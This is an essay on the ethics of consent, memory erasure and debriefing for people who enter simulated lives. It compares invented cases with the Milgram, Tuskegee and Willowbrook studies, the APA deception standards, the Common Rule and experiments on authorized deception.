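# Prior consent, memory erasure and debriefing for beings placed in simulations

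## Agreeing to a simulated life and forgetting the agreement

A simulated life is a period of conscious experience in a computed world that the subject believes is the ordinary world. People might one day choose such a life, and some might want to forget that they had chosen it. Informed consent is agreement by a person who knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. In *Informed consent and the exoself*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) asked how someone could enter a simulation without knowing that it is one and still have given informed consent.

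Yudkowsky's example comes from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, a television series about a teenage girl who fights vampires in the town of Sunnydale. He imagines a person who reprograms himself to be Buffy, forgets his outside self and lives through the second season, which "was NOT a happy season". The choice looks unobjectionable when he makes it, since he may have watched every episode and the grief ahead may be part of what he wants. But Buffy doesn't know that she agreed to any of it. She believes Sunnydale is the real world, and she mourns the people she loses there as real people.

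Yudkowsky compares two cases he considers fairly plain violations of informed consent. In one, a person instructs software outside his own mind (the "exoself" of the title) to rewrite him from scratch and trap him in a hell he cannot escape. In the other, a person copies himself and tortures the copy. Somebody chose each outcome, but the choice does not seem to cover the one who suffers. At the time, Yudkowsky was thinking about what motivations to give a seed AI (an AI designed to improve itself), and he wanted it to handle such a problem sensibly without a rule written for it. He sketched two answers. Subjunctive consent holds if the inhabitant, told the truth at any moment, would choose to return to the simulation. In overlay consent, an outer awareness knows the truth while the inner character feels and acts without it.

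In this section, the entrant is the mind that agrees, before the simulation starts, to live a simulated life. The inhabitant is the mind that lives in the simulation without knowing its life is simulated, whether or not it is the same person as an entrant. The creator is whoever builds or runs the simulation and controls what its inhabitants can know.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Informed consent and the exoself*, a follow-up sent the same day, wrote that someone might want to forget that a world is not real because knowing it detracts from the experience, though he thought only "a real purist" would go so far as to use either of his methods. Billy Brown (2000), replying under the same title, suggested that some simulations would explore how people behave in economies or in politics, and that the results would be spoiled if the inhabitants knew about the outside. Psychologists give much the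 same reason for misleading the people they study, which is one reason to take their rules as a guide here.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) had described much of this set-up a quarter of a century earlier in *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a person floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain, having any experience she likes. She picks two years' worth of experiences from a large library. While she is in the tank, she does not know she is there and thinks everything is actually happening. After two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours, chooses the next two years and goes back in.

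Nozick was asking whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, not writing about consent. He thought most people's reluctance to plug in for life showed that we want to do things, not merely experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person. But the tank is useful for thinking about consent because every two years the person learns again what her situation is and can decline to continue. In a second version, from 1989, she enters for the rest of her life and does not remember entering, so that, as Nozick puts it, "no pleasures will get ruined" by the discovery that a machine produced them. He also doubted that anyone on the machine would choose anything freely. The Buffy case resembles the 1989 version while the season runs.

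How much an entrant must forget depends on the simulation she enters. *Universe creation on a computer* (McCabe, 2018) describes a man whom a scientist kidnaps in his sleep and connects to a perfect duplicate of his surroundings. He can keep his memories of the real world, since nothing he sees conflicts with them. Someone who wakes in a world with a different geography and history has to lose her memories of the old world and receive apparent memories of the new one. The paper's most thorough erasure occurs in a game on a distant planet, which removes even the player's adult mental skills. She experiences birth and childhood inside the game and doesn't remember deciding to play.

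Memory erasure removes access to memories, either by suppression, which the creator can reverse, or by deletion, which is permanent. Something also has to replace the erased memories. In *Innocence Lost*, a paper on what follows if simulated lives become common, Dainton (2002) distinguishes simulations in which people keep their original psychology from those that replace it with other beliefs, desires and memories. He calls people in the second kind "doubly deceived", since neither their surroundings nor their own minds are what they seem. The fan who becomes Buffy is deceived in both ways, whereas a person who forgets only that she signed up, and otherwise keeps her own psychology, is deceived mainly about where she is.

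### Consent, deception and withholding

Informed consent has four parts. The researcher must disclose what will happen and what the risks are, and the person must understand this, agree voluntarily and be free to withdraw. The last two appear in the Nuremberg Code, the ten requirements for experiments on people that judges included in their verdict on Nazi doctors in August 1947. Its first point makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and its ninth lets the subject end the experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023, *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*).

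The same history shows that the parts of consent can fail separately. Starting in 1932, medical researchers at Tuskegee in Alabama enrolled hundreds of Black men with syphilis, many of whom did not know their diagnosis. The men thought they were getting free medical care, but the researchers withheld known treatments so they could observe the untreated disease. Without honest disclosure, the men could not consent to the study. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with disabilities, a research team infected children with hepatitis and cited their parents' signatures as consent. The parents probably believed that signing would move their child up a long waiting list, so their consent was not voluntary, and they may not have understood the risks.

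An entrant can do better than any of these people on the first three counts, because she can read a full description of the world, question the creator for a month and turn the offer down. But after agreeing she forgets what she knew, and so loses any reason to ask to leave. An ordinary research subject who is misled, by contrast, agrees in ignorance and learns the truth afterwards.

Kimmel (2011), in *Deception in psychological research*, distinguishes active deception, which is misleading someone about some aspect of the study, from passive deception, which is purposely withholding relevant information. The simulated case involves both. A creator who implants a false childhood deceives actively. One who removes the memory of the agreement and then says nothing might claim to be only withholding information, but the claim is weak because the creator has also built a world designed to seem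 like the only one.

A review board is a committee independent of the researchers that must approve a study on human subjects. Debriefing means telling a deceived person afterwards what was false and why, and dealing with the effects. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* describes it as perhaps the most common way for researchers to address the ethics of deception.

### Milgram's obedience study

Psychology got its research rules partly because of one experiment. Stanley Milgram recruited forty men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what he described as a study of memory and learning at Yale. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports that each man drew a slip of paper to see whether he would be "teacher" or "learner". Both slips read "Teacher", so the other man in the room, an accountant working for Milgram, always became the learner and was strapped to a chair next door.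 For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock generator, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The generator was fake, but each teacher first received a real 45-volt shock to convince him it worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent.

Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that about 1 percent of people would go to the end, but twenty-six of the forty participants did. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session.

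These men had agreed to take part in a different study from the one they were placed in. They were also less free to leave than it seemed. Milgram had told them that they could keep the $4.50 payment whatever happened after they arrived, and a man who kept refusing was allowed to stop. But the experimenter first gave him up to four scripted prods, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) reviews work by Gina Perry and others on the recordings and papers in Yale's archive, which show that the experimenter sometimes invented further prods. In a later version of the experiment, he prompted one woman 26 times.

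Milgram wrote that after each session his staff arranged a friendly reconciliation with the learner and tried to send the participant home in a state of well-being. Perry's archival research contradicts much of this account. Perry found that about three-quarters of the participants across the whole series, roughly 600 people, left the laboratory believing that they had shocked a man. Most got the full story only when Milgram mailed them a report almost a year later. Perry also found that only about half had fully believed in the shocks at the time, whereas Milgram had reported that, with few exceptions, participants believed in them. This second finding weakens the charge of harm a little and also shows a difference from the simulated case. A participant in a laboratory can notice that the learner's answers are odd, or reflect that Yale would hardly allow such a thing, but an inhabitant of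 a simulation who has no outside memories has no other world to compare with this one.

The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected at once. She did not want such experiments to proceed unless subjects knew the dangers of serious aftereffects and the researcher's remedies had clearly worked. Milgram replied with surveys in which most participants were glad to have taken part, and with psychiatrists' reports that none had come to harm. *Shock Treatment*, a later paper on restaging the study, argues that both overlooked how Milgram reconciled people to what they had done, which was by persuading them that causing suffering for the sake of science was acceptable. If so, a participant's later contentment is poor evidence that the deception was all right, because the deceiver helped produce that contentment. A creator who can edit memories could produce it far more reliably.

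Kimmel writes that the obedience research did much to prompt psychology's own standards on deception, while the worst medical cases, including Tuskegee, led to laws and review boards. He adds that before federal regulation, probably no department of social or behavioral science required a committee to review studies.

### Mara's thirty years

An invented case will make the comparison easier to follow. Mara is 40. A creator offers her thirty years of simulated life, which will take three days outside. She learns what sort of world it is, that the life will contain sorrow as well as happiness, and that while it lasts she will not know what it is. There are no exits along the way. She thinks it over and agrees. What happens next differs in four variants:

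- **Variant A:** the creator suppresses Mara's memories, including her memory of agreeing, and restores them at the end. She wakes with two lives to remember.
- **Variant B:** the creator deletes those memories for good. Whoever wakes after three days remembers the thirty simulated years and nothing of the first forty.
- **Variant C:** the creator copies Mara, removes the copy's memory of the agreement and sends the copy in. Mara goes home.
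- **Variant D:** the creator builds a new mind inside the simulation. It has no earlier life, so there is nothing to erase, and the only agreement on file is Mara's.

To live thirty years in three days, a mind must run about 3,650 times faster than normal. Neurons can't work that fast, so in every variant the mind inside the simulation must run on a computer. A slower version of A or B could use Mara's own brain, but it would take up thirty years of her life outside.

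All four variants assume that the inhabitant is conscious. Dainton thinks it is by no means certain that software minds would have experiences, and is much more confident about simulations that work by stimulating a living brain. McCabe goes further and argues that nobody could be embedded in a digital simulation, because the simulation is only ever a physical process in the computer's components. If McCabe is right, a digital simulation would have no inhabitants who could be wronged.

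The other assumption is that the inhabitant holds at least some false beliefs that matter to it. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that a simulated world is real to those who live in it, so an inhabitant's belief in its house or its neighbors may well be true. Even then, the creator misleads the inhabitant about where the world came from, who made it and, in variants A to C, the inhabitant's own past. Nozick gives a reason to think that people care about such things, which is that we would not want our children to have a happy life based on deceptions they would never detect.

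Dainton uses the name "Deception Objection" for the complaint that simulators deliberately deceive their subjects. He thinks it has considerable force against someone who simulates a whole civilization and so deceives billions of people for thousands of subjective years, but he regards a tired worker's couple of days in a virtual nineteenth-century England as very different. Mara's bargain has features of both cases. From outside it resembles the short holiday, but the inhabitant is deceived for thirty years and, in variant D, never asked for a holiday.

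In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Yudkowsky (2001) allowed that his life might be a simulation, though he believed it was not, and wrote that for most of his life he would not have consented to being kept unaware of it. He could imagine rules under which this refusal would not count if his future self were nearly certain to approve in retrospect, but he did not expect the rules to work that way.

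## The rules for deceiving research subjects

Nobody has written rules for simulated lives, but psychologists have worked for decades under rules for misleading the people they study. A researcher can't satisfy those rules by predicting that the subject will approve afterward. The main American texts are the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) and the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects, which covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports.

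### The psychologists' code

Standard 8.07 of the code covers deception. Part (a) allows psychologists to run a deceptive study only if its significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception and no effective method without deception is feasible. Part (b) forbids them to deceive prospective participants about a study reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Part (c) requires them to explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and to let the person withdraw their data. The association adopted the code in August 2002, and the amendments listed in the January 2017 edition changed other parts of it.

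Part (a) makes deception a last resort, a position that *Bending Our Ethics Code* describes as the smallest common denominator among psychologists. Part (b) is harder to apply to Mara because it can be read in two ways. The creator complies with the narrow reading, which forbids misleading people about the pain ahead, since Mara hears about the sorrow before she agrees. But the creator violates the broad reading, which forbids any deceptive study that the researcher expects to be very distressing, even if the subject was warned.

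The wording favors the narrow reading, because it covers "prospective participants" and Mara stops being one when she goes in. Some advice to researchers also supports that reading. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, a paper on experiments that make people feel excluded, recommends that researchers who can't avoid deception tell participants that unpleasant experiences may occur, even if they don't say which ones. But the broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better. A subject who remembers the warning can weigh her distress against her reasons for joining, and stop, but the inhabitant remembers neither the warning nor her reasons. Milgram's study would have had difficulty meeting the rule on either reading. Before the first session he might have claimed that he didn't foresee the trembling and nervous laughter, but he ran forty sessions, and that claim would have been hard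 to make about the later ones.

Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing more generally, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If scientific or humane values justify delaying or withholding this information, psychologists must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they find that a procedure has harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimize the harm.

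The two standards could conflict when a simulation ends. A creator who thought the truth would devastate an inhabitant might cite the humane exception in 8.08 to justify withholding it. But 8.07(c) sets a deadline for explaining deception and contains no such exception. Since the inhabitant's false belief is a central part of the design, 8.07(c) is the more specific rule and should prevail.

The right to withdraw data also works differently in a simulation. Mara could ask the creator to destroy the recordings of her thirty years, much as a laboratory subject could ask for a videotape to be destroyed. But if the data include a stored copy of the inhabitant's mind, destroying them might amount to killing someone. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that people who close the browser halfway through an online study miss both the full explanation and the chance to withdraw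 their data. A mind that exists only in a simulation would miss both too if the creator switched the simulation off without warning.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) object in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that a study can meet all three parts of 8.07 while hiding its use of deception from people whose decision to join might have been affected by knowing about it. This objection doesn't apply to Mara, because she knows about the deception when she agrees.

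### The Common Rule

eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government's online text of the Common Rule, was current to June 4, 2026. It contains two main routes to a deceptive study.

One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", in section 46.104(d)(3). The subjects must be adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explains that the exemption is for research where a board's review would probably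 add little protection.

A researcher using this exemption may deceive subjects about the nature or purposes of the study only if the subjects agree to take part after learning that they will be unaware of those things or misled about them. This is authorized deception, in which a person agrees in advance to be misled without knowing how. Mara also knows what her false belief will be. The exemption does not require a debriefing, and Campbell University's *Guidance Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2019) tells researchers only to consider one.

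The exemption probably never applied to creators of simulations, even short ones. Campbell's guidance limits it to communicating with subjects, giving them tasks and manipulating their surroundings. Placing subjects in a simulation is an extreme way of manipulating their surroundings, but removing their memories is unlike anything on that list.

The other route, in section 46.116(f), lets a review board waive informed consent or alter what it contains. The board must find and document that:

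- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the researcher could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researcher could not practicably use them in a form that hides people's identities;
- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
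- whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

A waiver removes the consent requirements, while an alteration changes some of them but not others, which the board has no power to change. Even with an alteration, the researcher must give subjects the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, and may not have them sign away their legal rights.

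A typical deceptive study needs an alteration because its consent form gives a false or incomplete account of the purpose. Mara's form could accurately state the purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, as the regulation requires. But the regulation also requires the form to say that she may stop at any time without penalty, which would be false because her bargain doesn't let her leave. The creator therefore needs an alteration too, and a board may grant one only if the risk is minimal.

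Universities often add their own conditions. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* limits every study that uses deception to minimal risk. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* generally excludes deception where the subject would have refused if fully informed. Mara passes this test, since she was fully informed and accepted. The test resembles Yudkowsky's subjunctive consent, but it concerns what the subject would have decided before the study, while Yudkowsky's condition depends on what the inhabitant would decide at any moment during the life. A woman who gladly signed up for thirty years might well decide differently after a death in the family in year twelve.

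### How far guidelines agree

Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Consent and Debriefing When Deceiving Participants*, systematically reviewed what research ethics guidelines recommend for deceptive studies. The guidelines roughly agreed on several general principles but differed significantly on whether and why consent and debriefing are necessary, under what conditions, and how researchers should carry them out. In a companion review of the same dataset, *Assessing the Acceptability of Individual Studies that use Deception*, Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022) counted 55 guidelines.

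The companion review by Verbeke and colleagues is more useful on risk. Most of the guidelines accept deception under certain conditions, but they set different limits on risk. Some allow no more than minimal risk, some require less than minimal risk or none, and others mention low risk without defining it. "Minimal" also has several meanings, including the risks of daily life, the risks of a routine test and no increase in risk at all. The Indian Council of Medical Research treats every deceptive study as carrying more than minimal risk. The review also found that the guidelines did not discuss how to assess the size or probability of particular harms, which leaves boards a lot of room to reach different conclusions.

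An earlier analysis examined nine guidelines on covert research, in which researchers study people without telling them. Five required that the research pose minimal risk, have sufficient scientific or social value, and be impossible to do equally well without deception. Three required only some justification, and one generally opposed covert research. Verbeke, Piasecki and colleagues (2024) still thought the guidance on safeguards such as debriefing was not coherent and precise enough.

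Guidelines define acceptable risk differently, so a creator could find one that allowed a borderline case, such as a short and pleasant simulation. She would find it harder to justify simulating a whole life, because most guidelines still keep the acceptable risk fairly low.

### A pleasant week and thirty years

Suppose the creator also offers Mara a simulated week in a quiet seaside town where nobody falls ill or dies. The creator would suppress her memories at the start and restore them at the end. At the speed of the longer simulation, the week would take less than three minutes outside. Suppose too that the creator is running both simulations for research, so the rules apply.

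| Rule | The pleasant week | Mara's thirty years (variant A) |
|---|---|---|
| Value: the worth of the study must justify the deception | Could pass, if the creator learns something useful, such as how people trade in an unfamiliar economy. | Could pass in principle, but the knowledge would have to justify decades of false belief. |
| Alternatives: no effective method without deception is feasible | Passes only if an entrant who knew the truth would behave too differently for the results to be useful. | Much harder to pass, because the creator must also show that a shorter deception would not do. |
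| Risk: no more than minimal, if a board alters consent | Could pass, if the memory suppression is safe and the town is as mild as the creator promises. | Fails, because thirty years bring serious harms that a short study does not. |
| Pain and distress: no deception about a study likely to cause them | Passes, because the creator can leave out illness and bereavement. | Passes on the narrow reading, since Mara had a warning, and fails on the broad one, since the creator can foresee severe grief. |
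| Duration: the exemption covers only brief interventions | Probably fails, since a week is long compared with a game or a set of puzzles, so the study would need a board's approval. | Fails, unless the board counts only the three days outside. |
| Advance agreement: the subject knows that she will be misled | Passes, because Mara knows this when she agrees. | Passes when Mara agrees, though in variant D the inhabitant has agreed to nothing. |
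| Later explanation: as early as is feasible | Passes, because she recovers the truth with her memories after seven days. | Could pass, though the truth arrives after thirty years of her experience; in variant B it reaches someone who can't remember agreeing. |

The week could meet every rule except brevity, and breaking that one only means the study needs a board's approval. The week could still do harm. Oregon State lists shame, guilt, a feeling of manipulation and "inflicted insight", which is possibly unwanted knowledge about oneself. Mara might treat someone in the seaside town badly and have to live with it, or become fond of someone there and miss them afterwards. But boards approve many studies that carry some risk of hurt feelings, and a careful creator could keep that risk low.

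A creator might argue that the thirty-year simulation poses only minimal risk. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater, in probability and magnitude, than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations, and an ordinary simulated life contains only the harms of daily life. But Mara would have faced three days of ordinary hazards at home, and the simulation exposes her to thirty years of them. The week-long simulation also exposes her to more ordinary hazards than she would have faced at home, but the risk from a week of them is small, and the creator has removed the worst. In variant D, this comparison is impossible because the inhabitant has no daily life outside the study.

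Some of the distress comes from the events of the life and some from the deception itself. The companion review found that guidelines make a similar distinction, with some limiting the risk of the whole study and others the risk that deception adds. Fear of death comes largely from the deception. Mara knew that she would wake after thirty years, but an inhabitant who falls gravely ill in year twenty thinks she is about to stop existing. She suffers that fear only because the creator removed the knowledge that would have relieved it. Grief can come from either source. The deaths of people around her may be real losses if those people are conscious, but if they only appear to be, she mourns for nobody, although the pain is just as bad.

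The creator could avoid most of the severe distress by simulating a life in which nobody ages, sickens or dies. But that would no longer be an ordinary human life, and researchers studying how people actually live would learn little from it. If other people in the simulation die, the inhabitant will expect to die too. To spare her that distress, the creator would have to give her false confidence about death or change her psychology, which would deepen the deception to make it more comfortable.

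The Common Rule does not specify how many hours count as "brief", and its drafters had no reason to consider a subject whose time runs at a different rate from time outside. Measured by the outside clock, the seaside week takes less time than most puzzles, and the thirty years take a long weekend. But the subject's protection should depend on her own time, because she experiences any pain or boredom at that rate.

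The choice of clock also affects oversight. Review boards must generally review continuing research at least once a year. A three-day study would end long before a yearly review by the outside clock, but reviews would be due every 2.4 hours if the year were measured in the inhabitant's time. A board may also suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm, but if its members take an hour to decide, the inhabitant will have lived through another five months.

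### Deception in riskier studies

The ban on deception above minimal risk depends on the claims that a deceived subject cannot give valid consent and that research without valid consent may pose no more than minimal risk. David Wendler, a bioethicist who co-wrote the placebo paper, disputed the first claim in 2020. He examined five arguments that deception always rules out valid consent, and concluded that it often does but not always. He therefore wants boards to recognize the conditions under which people can validly consent to a deceptive study. Otherwise, in his view, the rules will keep blocking valuable research, including studies that use deception to evaluate experimental treatments.

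His argument would widen what is allowed in variant A, though by less than one might expect. Mara could plausibly give valid consent to being deceived, because she knows what she will come to believe and why it will be false. If her consent is valid, admitting that the inhabitant is deceived no longer decides the case against the creator. But the main defect in Mara's consent was that she had no right to leave, so the creator would still need a separate argument that a person can validly give up her right to withdraw for thirty years.

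The broad reading of 8.07(b) would also remain an obstacle, as would the ordinary requirement that a board find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits to the subject and the importance of the knowledge. *Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk* (2020) reports no consensus on whether individuals should be able to consent to research with a high net risk, meaning risk that direct benefits to them do not justify. Wendler's argument does not apply to variant D, because the inhabitant gave no consent that could be valid or invalid.

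### When the entrant goes in for her own enjoyment

Research rules govern studies in which subjects bear risks mainly so that other people can learn something. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (Wendler 1996) considers only cases in which researchers deceive people for the good of science or medicine, not for the subjects' own good. The Common Rule similarly defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Yudkowsky's Buffy fan is buying something closer to a holiday, so he is not taking part in research.

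For such an entrant, the rule about value matters much less. He doesn't have to show that the world will learn anything from his season in Sunnydale, because his own wish to live it is reason enough. The rule about alternatives also matters less. A researcher must avoid deception if another method would work, but an entrant may prefer forgetting to playing along. The creator should still describe the less deceptive versions to him, as a researcher must disclose appropriate alternatives to a patient. The limit on risk is less strict too, because adults accept far more than minimal risk for their own pleasure when they climb mountains or race motorcycles. Climbers can usually turn back, though, which is a reason not to drop the limit completely.

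Advance agreement is still required and becomes more important, since the entrant's choice now justifies the deception, as scientific value did before. The narrow reading of 8.07(b) still applies for the same reason. If the creator hides how bad the season will be, the entrant hasn't chosen that season. The creator must still explain the deception afterwards, because the entrant asked to hold false beliefs only for a time. The ban on signing away legal rights also remains, at least if the creator is a business that profits from long stays.

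Independent review is more justified for these simulations than for most entertainment. Hotel guests who are mistreated will leave and warn others, but an inhabitant can't complain about a service she doesn't know she is using, so someone outside has to be able to notice if her life there is going badly.

These relaxations apply only where the one who enjoys the life also chose it. In variant C, Mara goes home while her copy lives the thirty years. If this was done for Mara's pleasure or profit, the copy bears the burden for someone else's benefit, much as a research subject does, and the stricter rules apply again. They also apply in variant D, where the inhabitant never had a chance to refuse. *Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk* says it is generally accepted that research should expose people who cannot consent only to low risks unless they might benefit directly. A creator of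 new minds would probably reply that the life itself is the direct benefit. The research rules can't be used to assess that reply, because they cover subjects who already exist when the study begins.

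## Agreeing in advance to be deceived

Wendler argued in 1996 that researchers should have to warn people before deceiving them, which the psychologists' code does not require. He called agreement given after such a warning "second-order consent". By 2005 he and his co-authors were calling it authorized deception. Mara's bargain looks like an extreme case of this. If a student's agreement makes an hour of deception acceptable, Mara's might make thirty years of it acceptable.

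### What the researcher tells people

Wendler's examples include Don Cherek's experiments on aggression. Cherek asked people to collect points by typing into a computer and told them that someone at a second computer might occasionally steal a few. Subjects could steal points back, protect their own for a short time or carry on collecting. There was no second person, and the subject's own computer took the points. Cherek measured aggression by how often subjects retaliated.

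For this to count as authorized deception, Cherek would have had to add a few sentences to the consent form. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends telling subjects that the investigators have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study because valid results require it. The researcher also says that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and promises to explain the misdescribed aspects once the person has taken part. She doesn't say which aspects they are, so Cherek's subjects could still have believed the thief was real.

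This gives the review board a second job, vouching to the subject for a description she can't check. In 1996 Wendler left this assurance out of his own draft because he thought mentioning nonexistent risks might put people off, though he accepted that tests might show the assurance was needed.

Researchers who give a warning sometimes soften it. In one study of the stimulant dexamfetamine, the consent form said only that some information "may be inaccurate". The placebo paper calls this an understatement at best, because the design involved lying to some participants about whether they were getting the drug. *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, an experiment at the University of Tübingen, warned participants that they might receive incomplete information, then told some who were doing real mental training that they were in the control group.

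Wendler also wants a warning when researchers mislead by silence. His test is whether people's ordinary assumptions would lead them to a false belief if nobody corrected them. A standard placebo trial needs no such warning, because the researchers tell people that some of them will get a dummy pill and that nobody will learn who until later. By the same test, a researcher misleads people if she says she is studying a drug's effect on "behavior in general" when she cares only about aggression, and a creator who merely said nothing to the inhabitant would be misleading too.

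### Why the deception itself needs consent

Wendler sets four conditions for acceptable deception, three of them adapted from the 1992 edition of the psychologists' code. Two of these, on the value of the study and on explaining the deception afterwards, are much like the current rules. The third, on risk, is broader than the current rule about pain and severe distress. Under it, researchers may never deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, such as risks, discomfort or unpleasant emotions. Wendler added the fourth himself, which is that researchers must tell people before they enroll that the study uses deception.

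The condition on risk may seem to make this warning unnecessary. If the researcher hides nothing that would have changed anyone's mind, everyone who agreed would also have agreed knowing the truth, and it is hard to see what they have lost.

Wendler's answer relies on a study by Michael Fleming, who wanted accurate answers about alcohol abuse. Because people with drinking problems often give misleading answers to direct questions, Fleming mixed his questions about alcohol with others about smoking, weight, exercise and drug use, and called the result a general health questionnaire. His subjects knew what the procedures were and that they would not benefit from them. He concealed only his interest in their drinking. Afterwards he told them about the deception and asked whether it had upset them. A third said that it had. Two-thirds of those would still take part in such research again, and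 the rest, one ninth of all the subjects, would not.

Fleming took these figures as support for his method, but Wendler draws the opposite lesson. The lie was about as mild as a lie in research can be, yet one person in nine was bothered enough to refuse any repeat. Wendler presumes that many of those who refused objected to being deceived at all. If so, deception is a risk in its own right. Researchers may not expose people to a risk without their agreement, at least where the study offers them no direct benefit, so researchers must disclose this risk along with the others.

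The inference has a gap because Fleming's questions didn't separate people who minded the deception from people who minded someone probing their drinking. The true share of unhappy subjects could also be higher than a ninth, since, as Wendler points out, people dislike seeing themselves as victims and may play down how much a deception hurt. He adds that a researcher can't use such figures to decide whether to run a study, because she has to deceive people first to collect the figures.

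A warning also lets people mention unusual concerns. Someone with a strong fear of yellow walls can tell the researcher before the study starts. But a person who thinks computer games are immoral has no reason to bring this up with Cherek, because he has told her she is playing against a human. If he warns her that part of the description is false, she can at least raise the things that matter most to her. Mara, who knows exactly what she will wrongly believe, can object to any of it.

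Wendler thinks that once researchers give this warning, the person's own agreement justifies the deception, so researchers no longer have to justify it by the benefit to others. He admits that this could make deception too easy and that mild cases might lead to harmful ones. One of his safeguards is that researchers will hesitate to do serious harm if they have to confess it afterwards. That safeguard is weaker against a creator, who could adjust the deceived being's feelings before confessing.

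### Trust in honest studies

Unannounced deception also harms people who were not deceived themselves. Once subjects learn that researchers sometimes lie without warning, Wendler argues, they have no reason to believe a researcher who says her study is honest. He worries most about cancer and AIDS trials, where a patient's life can depend on trusting researchers. If researchers always announced deception, people could take the absence of a warning as a sign that a study was honest.

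Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, found similar worries among 27 people in Liverpool: fourteen family doctors, eight psychiatrists and five patients who had experienced depression. Almost all rejected a trial in which participants would learn of the deception only at the end. One doctor said he couldn't admit to lying about a trial and then expect patients to believe him about their children's health. More of the group accepted authorized deception than any other version, though all five patients said they would probably join a trial that used vaguer wording, such as "you will probably receive a placebo".

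Announcing deception would restore less trust if creators erase memories. A patient in an ordinary drug trial can reread her consent form and see that it contains no warning, but a woman who wonders whether her whole life is simulated learns nothing from not remembering a warning, because she wouldn't remember one if it were. Honesty would still matter to people considering an offer, because Mara has to rely on the creator's description of the life. She would have good reason to doubt that description if creators were known to run simulations on people who had never agreed.

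### Whether a warning spoils the results

Researchers object on practical grounds that people who know something is false may spend the session trying to work out what it is, and so stop behaving naturally. Several teams have tested whether this happens.

Holmes and Bennett (1974) told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. No shocks followed. The researchers had told one group beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception to get unbiased responses, but had not told another. The two groups didn't differ in reported anxiety, pulse or breathing rate. But as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out, the warning was about "a few experiments", and the students had no particular reason to apply it to this one.

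In a more realistic experiment, Wiener and Erker (1986) gave 68 psychology students transcripts from an actual rape trial, told some of them the true verdict and others a false one, and measured how they assigned responsibility for the rape. Half of the students had a consent form saying that "you may be purposefully misinformed", but this made no difference to their judgments. The placebo paper is cautious about both experiments because psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone warns them.

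The first evidence from patients comes from Boter and colleagues (2004), who told patients that the researchers were withholding details about the purpose of a clinical study. This had no substantial effect on how many enrolled. The researchers only withheld information, however, and patients might react differently if told on the form that researchers would make false statements.

Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested a warning that used the recommended wording almost exactly. They told 40 adults, mostly students, that a moisturizer was a new anesthetic cream called Alevocaine. Each person rated the pain from a heated plate on the forearm. During the early trials, the experimenter secretly lowered the heat under the "Alevocaine", but not under the comparison cream, so that it seemed to work. In the final trial the heat was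 the same under both creams, so any remaining difference in the ratings was a placebo effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, that effect averaged 1.05 points in the 20 people who had read the warning and 1.40 points in the 20 who hadn't.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to estimate it precisely. Based on the published averages and spreads, the warning might have lowered the effect by as much as 1.6 points or raised it by as much as 0.9, a wide range when the whole effect is little more than one point. The evidence on whether the warning caused suspicion is somewhat better. Nine of the warned participants and seven of the others had wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug, so most of the doubt seems to have had causes other than the warning.

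In *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*, Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test at a hospital in Mumbai, with 222 patients who needed a wisdom tooth removed. Every patient received the same painkiller, in a packet labelled either "expensive" or "inexpensive". Half had first read a form telling them that the researchers would deceive them in some way. The median pain score was 2 out of 10 with the warning and 3 without it, and again the difference was not significant. The team had planned to show that the two methods were equivalent, but the lack of a significant difference does not by itself show this.

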